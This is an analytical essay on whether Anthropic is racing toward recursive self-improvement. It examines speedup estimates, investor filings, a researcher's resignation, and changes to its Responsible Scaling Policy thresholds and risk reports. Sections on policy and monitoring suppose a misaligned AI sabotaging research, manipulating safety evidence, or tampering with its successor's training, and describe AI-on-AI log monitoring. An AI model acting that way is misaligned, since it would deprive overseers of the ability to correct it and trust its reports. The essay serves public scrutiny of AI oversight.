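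Kwa therefore uses a model from economics in which extra code always helps, but by less and less. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, producing eight times as much code makes the researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight). Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If Claude also uses nearly twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the figure falls to around 2. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with these assumptions.

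Faster researchers still have to wait for chips, and some of the improvement in models comes from training them with more computing power, which faster coding doesn't increase. Redwood Research estimates that researchers who did everything four times as fast would make discoveries about 2.15 times as fast. It also estimates that about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Researchers would have to work about 5.3 times as fast to double the overall pace.

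In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) puts the requirement higher, at perhaps ten times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, argues that faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that their best internal model made them about twelve times as fast. That would fit Cotra's estimate, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

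The lower estimates are harder to reconcile with a doubling. With Kwa's estimate of 2.5, Redwood's formula implies that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Kwa's estimate was for the second quarter of 2026, and stronger models may have made a big difference by October. If they didn't, the index may exaggerate the acceleration, or the formulas may underweight what researchers can do with more help. The material that Anthropic removed probably includes the evidence that would show which explanation is right.

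### Who decides what to research

Under Amdahl's law, the work that Claude doesn't speed up limits the overall speedup. If Claude did 95% of the work, the maximum speedup would rise from 5 times to 20 times, but progress would still depend on the people doing the remaining 5%. At Anthropic, those people choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Sceptics think this judgement is the bottleneck, and that without it Claude is a capable assistant that could never drive AI progress alone.

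Some of the best evidence for the sceptics comes from METR. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on work relevant to AI research and found fast progress overall. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

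The gap plausibly comes from how models are trained. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This works well when a computer can check the answer in seconds. A research direction may take months to produce results, and even then it can be hard to tell whether the choice was good or the team was lucky.

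Anthropic tried to measure Claude's judgement directly. It looked at real sessions in which its researchers used Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

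In these moments, the researcher's choice was easy to improve on. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Claude can often find a better option when someone has gone wrong, but a company that let it choose every step would also lose many good decisions. Whether the gains would outweigh the losses depends on how often researchers go wrong, and Anthropic gives no figure for that. The rise from 51% to 64% is stronger evidence that Claude's judgement is improving than that its judgement is already good.

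Anthropic replies to the sceptics that great ideas are a small part of AI research. Breakthroughs like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this. Even if Claude never develops good research taste, each person who has it can now direct much more work. AI may also develop taste eventually, just as it learned to explain jokes.

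Anthropic is probably right that research can go much faster even if Claude's judgement doesn't improve, because it matters less how promising an idea is when trying it takes almost no effort. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them.

This works less well for expensive experiments. Anthropic says its staff now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue, so someone has to decide which ones get the scarce chips. If people choose badly, Claude will only help them reach a dead end sooner. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details of METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

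### What stage Anthropic has reached

In engineering and in experiments with a clear goal, Anthropic has reached the middle stage of RSI, in which AI does most of the work and people direct it. In research as a whole, it seems to be just entering that stage. One employee described the situation in May as one where "humans have ideas" and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times as fast as before. In the weak-to-strong project, the agents also came up with the ideas, but it was a demonstration on a problem that suited them.

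No public evidence suggests that Anthropic has reached full RSI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life", according to Bot Mutiny. The Future of Life Institute writes that Anthropic's filing shows the "recursive loop is in full swing". That is fair if the loop only means that Claude helps build the next Claude, but not if it means RSI in the institute's own, narrower sense, because Claude can't yet build itself.

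## Is Anthropic trying to build self-improving AI first?

Anthropic is trying to hand as much AI research to Claude as it can, and it has told investors that this helps it compete. There is weaker evidence that it wants to reach full recursive self-improvement before anyone else, and little public evidence on whether it has given up safety to go faster.

The phrase "races to build it first" could mean at least four things:

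1. Anthropic uses AI tools in its research.
2. Anthropic aims to automate AI research completely, so that Claude builds the next Claude.
3. Anthropic aims to get there before its rivals.
4. Anthropic gives up safety for speed.

None of these implies the next. A university lab can use Claude to debug its code without racing anyone. A company could want full automation but be content to let others get there first, perhaps because it hoped to learn from their accidents. It could also badly want to be first without skipping any safety tests.

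Nobody disputes that Anthropic uses AI tools, since Claude writes most of its code. But nearly every software company now uses them, so *The MisAnthropic Statement* can't be objecting to that. The dispute is about the other three claims, because many readers will take "races" to mean that Anthropic is cutting corners as well as trying to win.

### How much of the research Anthropic wants to automate

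In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". Companies delegate on purpose, so Anthropic was describing its own choice as well as where the technology is heading.

The same report has a timeline of how people have built Claude. It starts with staff writing code on laptops and moves through chatbots and coding agents to today's agents, which can work for hours and pass tasks to other agents. The last entry, dated "20XX?" and headed "Closing the loop", describes full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which Claude could continuously improve itself.

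Anthropic words this entry as a possibility and writes elsewhere in the report that RSI "is not inevitable". But the timeline runs through Anthropic's own history and ends with the closed loop, which would be an odd way to present something the company merely feared.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said he had imagined that developers would make models that were good at coding and AI research, then use them to produce the next generation faster, creating a loop. He was explaining why he expected rapid progress, and he might have been talking about the industry as a whole. But Anthropic has since done more or less what he described.

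Anthropic's leaders have also said when they expect AI research to become fully automated. In January 2026, Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its next generation, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May, Jack Clark saw a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Clark added that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further". Jared Kaplan said humanity would have to decide by about 2030 whether to allow the technology, but gave no date for its arrival.

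Clark's forecast is bolder than the report he co-wrote with Marina Favaro a month later. There, they called full RSI plausible but thought it more likely that people would still choose the research directions. The forecast and the report are consistent if a model could train its successor while people still told it what to aim for. Otherwise, Clark forecast RSI more confidently in May than he was willing to in Anthropic's name in June.

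Clark was talking about any AI model, not just Claude, and a person can predict something while dreading it, so his forecast alone doesn't show that Anthropic plans to build self-improving AI. But the forecasters here run one of the few companies that could make the prediction come true. If forecasters are already working to bring about what they predict, their forecast is good evidence of what they want.

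Clark has given a public-spirited reason for talking about RSI. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that he wanted lawmakers to know about it before they started to hear about it in earnest, and that he said societies would need tools to verify that the work of AI systems is correct and "aligned with human intentions". This explains why Anthropic publishes its figures, but not why it delegates the work.

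Kaplan's remark is awkward for Anthropic because if humanity must decide whether AI may train its own successors, someone has to ask people before the matter is settled. Anthropic is handing research over to AI gradually, first the code, then the experiments, then some of the ideas, and no single step is large enough that anyone outside the company would expect to be consulted.

Anthropic has told investors that it doesn't intend to let Claude build its successors without meaningful human oversight. So it has disclaimed full RSI in the strict sense, in which people play no part. But Anthropic could still have Claude do all the research while a few people watch and approve it. That would be consistent with what it told investors, and it matches the fully automated future that Favaro and Clark describe, in which people mostly supervise and check. Anthropic seems to be aiming for something like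 this, or at least hasn't ruled it out.

### The 2023 investor deck

The critics' oldest evidence is a presentation that Anthropic showed to investors in 2023, which TechCrunch obtained and reported on that April. Anthropic wanted to build a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times as capable as the strongest AI at the time, and it expected to spend a billion dollars on this over eighteen months.

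Anthropic also promised investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". The Future of Life Institute quotes this phrase to show that the company "has been building toward RSI all along".

TechCrunch connected the phrase to constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic had already published, which makes it less incriminating than it sounds. A model answers a question, criticises its own answer against a written list of principles and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the improved version. Then an AI model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and these choices guide further training. The method saves the company from paying people to compare huge numbers of answers, but people still write the principles, design the training and decide whether it has worked.

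Constitutional AI uses AI to help make AI, so it counts as RSI in the very loose sense of the term. But a model that evaluates its own outputs is far from one that runs AI research. The phrase "AI self-teaching" therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic planned full RSI in 2023, which would take a passage about automating its researchers.

Another passage in the deck, which the institute doesn't quote, is much better evidence for the charge. Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", and it was asking for money to be one of them. So in 2023 Anthropic believed, or wanted investors to believe, that companies had only a few years left to gain a lasting lead.

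Anthropic didn't say that self-improvement would be the reason for the outcome it predicted. TechCrunch quotes the prediction together with a sentence about models that could begin to automate large parts of the economy, which suggests that Anthropic may have expected the leaders to earn more money, buy more chips and train better models. But AI that speeds up research would have the same effect, and Amodei made nearly the same argument about countries in January 2025.

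There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the deck. Start-ups raising money routinely tell investors that the window is closing, and Anthropic wrote of "companies" in the plural, so it was describing a leading group and not a single winner. The prediction that rivals would be unable to catch up also doesn't look very good so far. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, after a rough patch in which its models were relatively less useful in practice.

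The deck shows that Anthropic wanted to be among the leaders when it mattered and thought latecomers would never catch up, which is a strong reason to hurry.

### Is "closing the loop" the business plan?

On the cover of the S-1, Anthropic gives its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance this purpose against its shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The purpose does not require the company to be first at anything, and it is so broad that almost any strategy would fit it.

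According to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) to investors as a "competitive advantage". *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) gives, in Ukrainian, a passage in which Anthropic writes about its plans for monitoring and reducing risk as it gets closer to what people have called "recursive self-improvement". Anthropic therefore knows that it is moving toward RSI.

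Anthropic does expect to gain on its rivals by using AI in research, but a company can expect that advantage without trying to reach full RSI first.

Mowshowitz reads much more into the filing. His main takeaways include that Anthropic's "core business plan" is closing the loop (by which he means RSI), and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If he is right, the signatories' charge is close to proven, because a company whose survival depends on RSI can't risk letting others have it for long.

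The accounts only partly support him. "Closing the loop" is wrong as a description of how Anthropic makes its money today. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. More than 11,900 customers had each paid at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. These customers pay for a model that already exists, and would presumably keep paying if people did all the research on the next one.

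But the offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times the roughly $68 billion it would take in each year if it kept earning $17 billion a quarter. Buyers at that price expect the company to become far larger, which means selling much better models. Automated research is one of the most obvious ways to get them. Mowshowitz's reading is plausible on this point, although investors could expect similar growth if models improved at the old pace and more businesses learned to use them.

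Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That averages about $45 billion a year, which is less than the company's present revenue. So Anthropic doesn't need a self-improving Claude to pay the bill, unless most of it is due early or customers leave.

The commitments also don't show what the chips are for. In a video for investors, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said that the company uses all four major families of chips both to train Claude and to answer customers' requests, according to a transcript by Willison (2026). A huge order for chips might therefore mean that Anthropic wants to automate research, or that a lot of people want to use Claude.

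A risk factor is also weak evidence of a company's plans. Companies list everything that could make them lose to competitors, including failures to hire good staff or protect their trademarks, whether or not these are central to the business. Mowshowitz calls such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate", although he thinks some parts still count. He also published his reading on 28 October, five days before Anthropic filed the amended version in which it promises to keep people in control of frontier development.

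Mowshowitz's conclusion would hold up better if it were narrower. AI that builds AI is central to how Anthropic expects to stay competitive, and the company has told investors so. It would be very hard for Anthropic to give this up while its rivals carried on. This explains why it could not accept coming last by a wide margin, but not why it would need to come first. A company in that position could be satisfied with reaching full automation at the same time as the others, or a little later.

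The new shareholders can't force Anthropic to hurry, because the voting structure in its *S-1/A-1* leaves the co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in control. If Anthropic goes faster than it should, its founders and trustees won't be able to blame a shareholder vote.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The best-known accusation of racing from inside Anthropic came on 8 September 2026, when Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the company. He had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI over three years. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he also said that both employers were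 more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly. By the next day, his post had more than 115 million views.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have owned his shares in the company outright. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the shares ten weeks before the largest stock market listing in history probably cost him a lot of money, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote.

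It is weaker evidence that he was right. People who work at a company can see things that outsiders can't, such as what managers praise and what they worry about in meetings. Coxon says that both companies are preoccupied with each other, and his is one of the few public accounts from someone who has worked at both. But if Anthropic's shares follow the technology industry's usual schedule, with nothing vesting in the first year, he had been there for only about ten months. Axios also describes his post as setting out a broad view that the technology could end humanity. That view can be correct even if Anthropic has never skipped a test, and an employee can hold it without having seen any particular decision go wrong.

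Amodei later gave an account of the resignation on television, but Coxon disavowed that account, so Coxon's own words are the better guide to why he left.

Coxon's charge differs from the one in the MisAnthropic Statement because he accused OpenAI of the same thing. If each company is trying to beat the other, both are racing. His testimony supports the word "races" fairly well, but it gives no reason to think Anthropic wants to be first more than OpenAI does.

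### When Anthropic has held back

Amodei has said that a "race to the top", his phrase for pushing rivals towards better safety practices by example, does not mean rushing to build first. He also wrote in September that RSI must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". These statements deserve some weight, since publishing them would make it harder for a chief executive to push his staff to win at any cost. But people who are racing often deny it, and "if at all" would be more convincing if Anthropic had at some point decided not to pursue RSI.

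Anthropic's best example of restraint dates from the summer of 2022, when it finished training the first version of Claude and chose not to release it. TIME reported in 2024 that the company wanted to do more safety testing and avoid setting off a race to build more powerful systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became widely known within weeks. Anthropic may have lost billions of dollars by waiting, although no one can know whether Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT.

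Holding back in 2022 was a real sacrifice, and it counts against the idea that Anthropic will always take a lead when it can. But it happened before the company had a product to sell. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and by April reporters had the deck telling investors that latecomers would never catch up. One could conclude that the company learned from 2022 that if it held back, someone else would start the race.

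A more recent example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the public in the spring of 2026. Anthropic gave up sales and spared the public some risk. But Anthropic's own researchers used the model, and they estimated that it made them about four times as productive.

A company that keeps a model off the market slows the race for customers, but not the race to automate research, which takes place inside the company. Holding back could even widen its lead, since its researchers would have a better model than anyone limited to public ones. To show restraint about recursive self-improvement, Anthropic would have to keep a strong model away from its own research teams or use it only for safety work. Neither of its two examples of holding back involved anything like that.

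Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was also "urging an industrywide pause in AI development" as it prepared to go public. According to Mowshowitz, however, the S-1 makes clear that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic may sincerely want a pause and dislike the race, but it is still taking part in the race while it waits for others to stop.

The deck, the talk of competitive advantage and Coxon's account suggest that Anthropic wants to be at or near the front when AI research becomes automated. The call for an industry-wide slowdown suggests that it would rather everyone got there more slowly. The signatories have a reasonable case if "first" means ahead of the companies Anthropic trusts less. If they mean that Anthropic aims to achieve full RSI before anyone else, they are inferring that goal from the company's behaviour, because none of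 the passages they and their allies quote states it.

### Has Anthropic given up safety for speed?

Anthropic pays extra to go faster. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than power it books years ahead. According to Rijo, this was one of the two main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. But revenue also grew by almost half that quarter, so much of the rented power may have gone to customers who were already waiting. Giving up profit for speed also doesn't necessarily mean compromising safety.

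The Future of Life Institute makes the more relevant complaint that in 2026 Anthropic abandoned promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause unsafe development. Withdrawing such a promise leaves a company free to continue when it would otherwise have had to stop, which is a reason to trust it less. To show that Anthropic has used this freedom, its critics would need to identify a model that it trained or released before finishing safety work it had considered necessary.

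Anthropic's admission that it once failed to notice a large acceleration in its own research comes closer to showing that it trades safety for speed. But a company can't make that trade deliberately without knowing how fast it is moving, so the failure looks more like carelessness. That is still a problem for Anthropic's defence that it is being careful.

Two kinds of internal record would do most to settle the question. The first would show how Anthropic divides its computing power and its researchers' time between safety and capabilities, and whether safety's share has grown as Claude has made research faster. Anthropic dropped the part of METR's assessment that would have covered the computing power. The second would show how often safety staff asked for more time before a training run or a release, and how often they got it. If they usually got it even when a competitor was about to release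 something, Anthropic is in a hurry but not reckless. If they usually didn't, the signatories' claim that Anthropic "races" understates the problem.

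## What limits has Anthropic set on using AI for AI research?

Anthropic has set few firm limits on using AI for AI research. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it mostly promises to monitor this work closely, protect it from theft and sabotage, and publish reports about it. Until February 2026, it also promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. That promise now depends largely on what its rivals do. On 10 November, eight days before *The MisAnthropic Statement* went online, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the policy's threshold for AI research.

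### The promises of 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company pledged in that first version not to build or release potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The 2023 version had no threshold for AI research. The closest was one for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help.

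In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded self-copying to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests, and added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. It worried that such AI could lead to unpredictable advances, too fast for the company to evaluate the risks.

In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI R&D threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. It would cross the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which counts both extra computing power and better algorithms. If a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how it had mitigated them.

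On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said on its policy page that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Despite this determination, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

| Version | Capability that matters | What Anthropic promised |
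|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Copying itself and adapting without help | Stricter safeguards |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Significantly advancing AI development | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Automating entry-level research; separately, dramatic acceleration | The same, with a written case on misalignment at the entry-level threshold |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of AI progress into one | Safety goals and public reports; delays only under conditions about rivals |
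| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubling the overall pace of progress | The same as in 3.0 |

### What version 3 changed

Since version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was in force when the signatories published their statement, says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

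Under the recommendations, a developer whose AI crosses the research threshold should make a strong argument that nobody, even with a leading state's backing, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the models themselves have dangerous goals. By then, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the argument, so the developer should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. A company that had to meet this standard before continuing might have to stop for a long time.

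Anthropic promises to delay development for this reason in only two situations. In the first, it has or will imminently develop a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the AI research threshold), and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make the strong argument or no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have such a model can make the strong argument. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

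This doesn't cover a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation that worries people most. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and needs a year to make its safety argument. It could wait until its lead was nearly gone, then continue without the argument. And if three of its four competitors had excellent safeguards but the fourth did not, Anthropic would be released from its promise to match those safeguards.

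Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found lists of required controls for future models too rigid. It concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it had caused the harm it describes.

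Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had argued for the change, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. But he acknowledged that "it's been easy to get the impression" that the company had bound itself. The commitment was always weaker than it sounded because Anthropic could rewrite it, but anyone who took a job there because of it has a fair complaint. Fortune noted in June that Anthropic was advocating an industry-wide pause only months after dropping its own pledge to do something similar.

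### Did Anthropic remove the tripwires?

The Future of Life Institute accuses Anthropic of abandoning its promises to pause unsafe development and of "removing key tripwires for RSI" (recursive self-improvement). The accusation about pausing is largely correct, although Anthropic kept its commitment to delay under certain conditions. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this adds little because any company is free to consider pausing.

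The accusation about tripwires is partly right. Anthropic has removed the entry-level research threshold, the one Claude was about to reach, or at least the one Anthropic could no longer confidently say Claude hadn't reached. Anthropic concedes in version 3.4 that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds".

Some of the old rule remains in another part of the policy. Anthropic now has a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It covers systems that AI companies use so heavily that the systems could manipulate how their successors are trained. Under the old rule, Anthropic had to explain how it had mitigated the risks from misaligned models. Now it promises to describe the risk in its reports, and says it expects to be able to make a strong argument that its models won't commit catastrophic sabotage.

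The threshold for dramatic acceleration also remains, but crossing it has different consequences. Before 2026, Anthropic could not keep training or deploying a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Now it can, unless one of the conditions about competitors applies. The institute would be more accurate if it wrote that Anthropic had removed one threshold and dropped the safeguard requirement attached to the other. Even the old requirement would not have stopped the company automatically, because it could have continued once it judged its safeguards adequate.

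### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic can now meet the AI research threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as "within a factor of 5". The other is for AI progress to accelerate dramatically, mainly because AI is doing the research.

Dramatic acceleration means making as much progress in one year as Anthropic would otherwise make in two. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together have the effect of nine times as much computing power. Two such years would give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so to double its pace Anthropic would have to achieve an 81-fold increase in a single year, not an 18-fold one.

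The new pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research and not from other causes, such as hiring or buying more chips. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

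Anthropic has clarified this definition twice since February. In April, it specified that doubling its researchers' productivity would not meet the threshold. In July, it addressed the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose good ideas were running out, so that progress without AI had slowed from nine-fold to three-fold a year, and AI brought it back up to nine-fold. AI would have doubled the pace of progress, because two years of three-fold progress amount to nine-fold. But Anthropic would not have met the threshold, because its models would be improving no faster than before.

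The July change makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway progress. Anthropic writes that it wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which would not include steady progress. But the pace of progress is a poor measure of how much people still control. Claude could do nearly all of Anthropic's research without meeting the acceleration test, as long as progress stayed steady. Anthropic would then meet the threshold only when Claude could replace all the researchers, which would be too late to give much early warning.

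### What Anthropic's risk reports found

Under version 3, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research in any field.

METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's risk report but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. On the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because there were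 no public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took account of corrections that Anthropic planned to make, but still found the report's support for its conclusion inadequate.

By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than any model it sold. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, but it was not slowing development in general.

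Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude might well notice a gap in the reasoning, but its review would be untrustworthy if Claude were misaligned in the way the assessment is supposed to rule out.

Anthropic privately estimated that the acceleration of AI research was just under the factor of two that would meet the threshold, and Brinsa reports that the company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then.

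*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold, so the two organisations did not disagree very much. But the measurements, including METR's later estimate for October, are too imprecise for such an exact threshold. A company that honestly wanted to know whether it had crossed the threshold could easily be wrong by several months in either direction.

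### How "may imminently meet" became "have met"

On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra argued, based on METR's findings, that Anthropic had already met it. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a safety document dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers.

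The next day, Anthropic amended its S-1 again to say it had now determined that "we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. As Zinner points out, this doesn't contradict the system card, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. The policy lets Anthropic count expected as well as observed acceleration. This is a good rule, because test scores can show that research has sped up only after that research has happened.

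The Future of Life Institute was still quoting "may imminently meet" on 18 November, so it missed the stronger admission. The admission was easy to miss, as Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The amendment that contained it also dropped the sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Outsiders have very little evidence to check the determination against. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected and when. It also removed forecasts about future models from METR's published assessment. The admission is probably sincere, because it invites scrutiny from regulators and critics, although a company selling shares may not mind investors hearing that its research is speeding up.

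### What Anthropic must do now

Now that Anthropic has met the threshold, its own plan commits it to more security, monitoring and reporting. It must complete "moonshot" research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-funded attackers. It must test Claude's alignment systematically, partly by studying what happens inside the model. It must also become better at finding jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) than the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes. It must report on all of this and have at least one independent expert review the reports.

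Anthropic had started on some of this well before November, and had launched the moonshot projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reached its jailbreak goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with bug bounties for its biological weapons safeguards. This work is useful, but stopping customers from getting weapons advice does nothing to control research inside Anthropic.

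The measure most directly relevant to self-improvement is what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state. The company would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that conflicts with Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how Claude should behave. If a model tried to tamper with its successor's training, there would be a record. But people could read only a small part of the logs, so they would rely on one AI system to report on another. In its S-1, Anthropic warns that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes on more of the company's work.

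None of these measures would reduce the amount of research that Claude does, and not all of them are firm promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, says the company's commitment at this threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public plan. Anthropic writes that the goals in this plan "are not hard commitments".

In the November filing, the company also said it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. The point of setting a threshold in advance is to decide what to do before there is pressure to carry on.

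### Would the policy stop a move to full RSI?

The policy would mostly document a move to full recursive self-improvement. It could slow that move if Anthropic were clearly ahead of everyone else, but it would probably not stop it.

It isn't obvious whether Anthropic's promise to delay when clearly ahead already applies. The promise concerns a highly capable model, and Anthropic says it met the threshold because of its overall progress and its expectations, not because of any current model. But the promise also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", which seems to fit a company that expects its future models to double the pace of progress. Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no competitor was about to have such a model too. It will rarely have that evidence, because competitors keep their best models secret, as Anthropic does with Model 2.

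Anthropic's leaders also decide how to apply the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, currently Sam McCandlish, make the final decision on whether the risks are acceptable. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other companies are creating anyway. The same two executives propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. The April and July revisions had sensible reasons, and Anthropic published both. But a company is not tightly bound by a threshold that it can redefine as it gets close. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes the rules as "serious but not literal".

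Documentation can still help, because many people would know if Claude began to run the research, and some of them could object. Anthropic's reports must cover any internal model that it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", even if it never sells the model. At least 200 employees must see the full reports, and staff can report violations anonymously. An outside reviewer can contradict the company in public, as METR has done twice.

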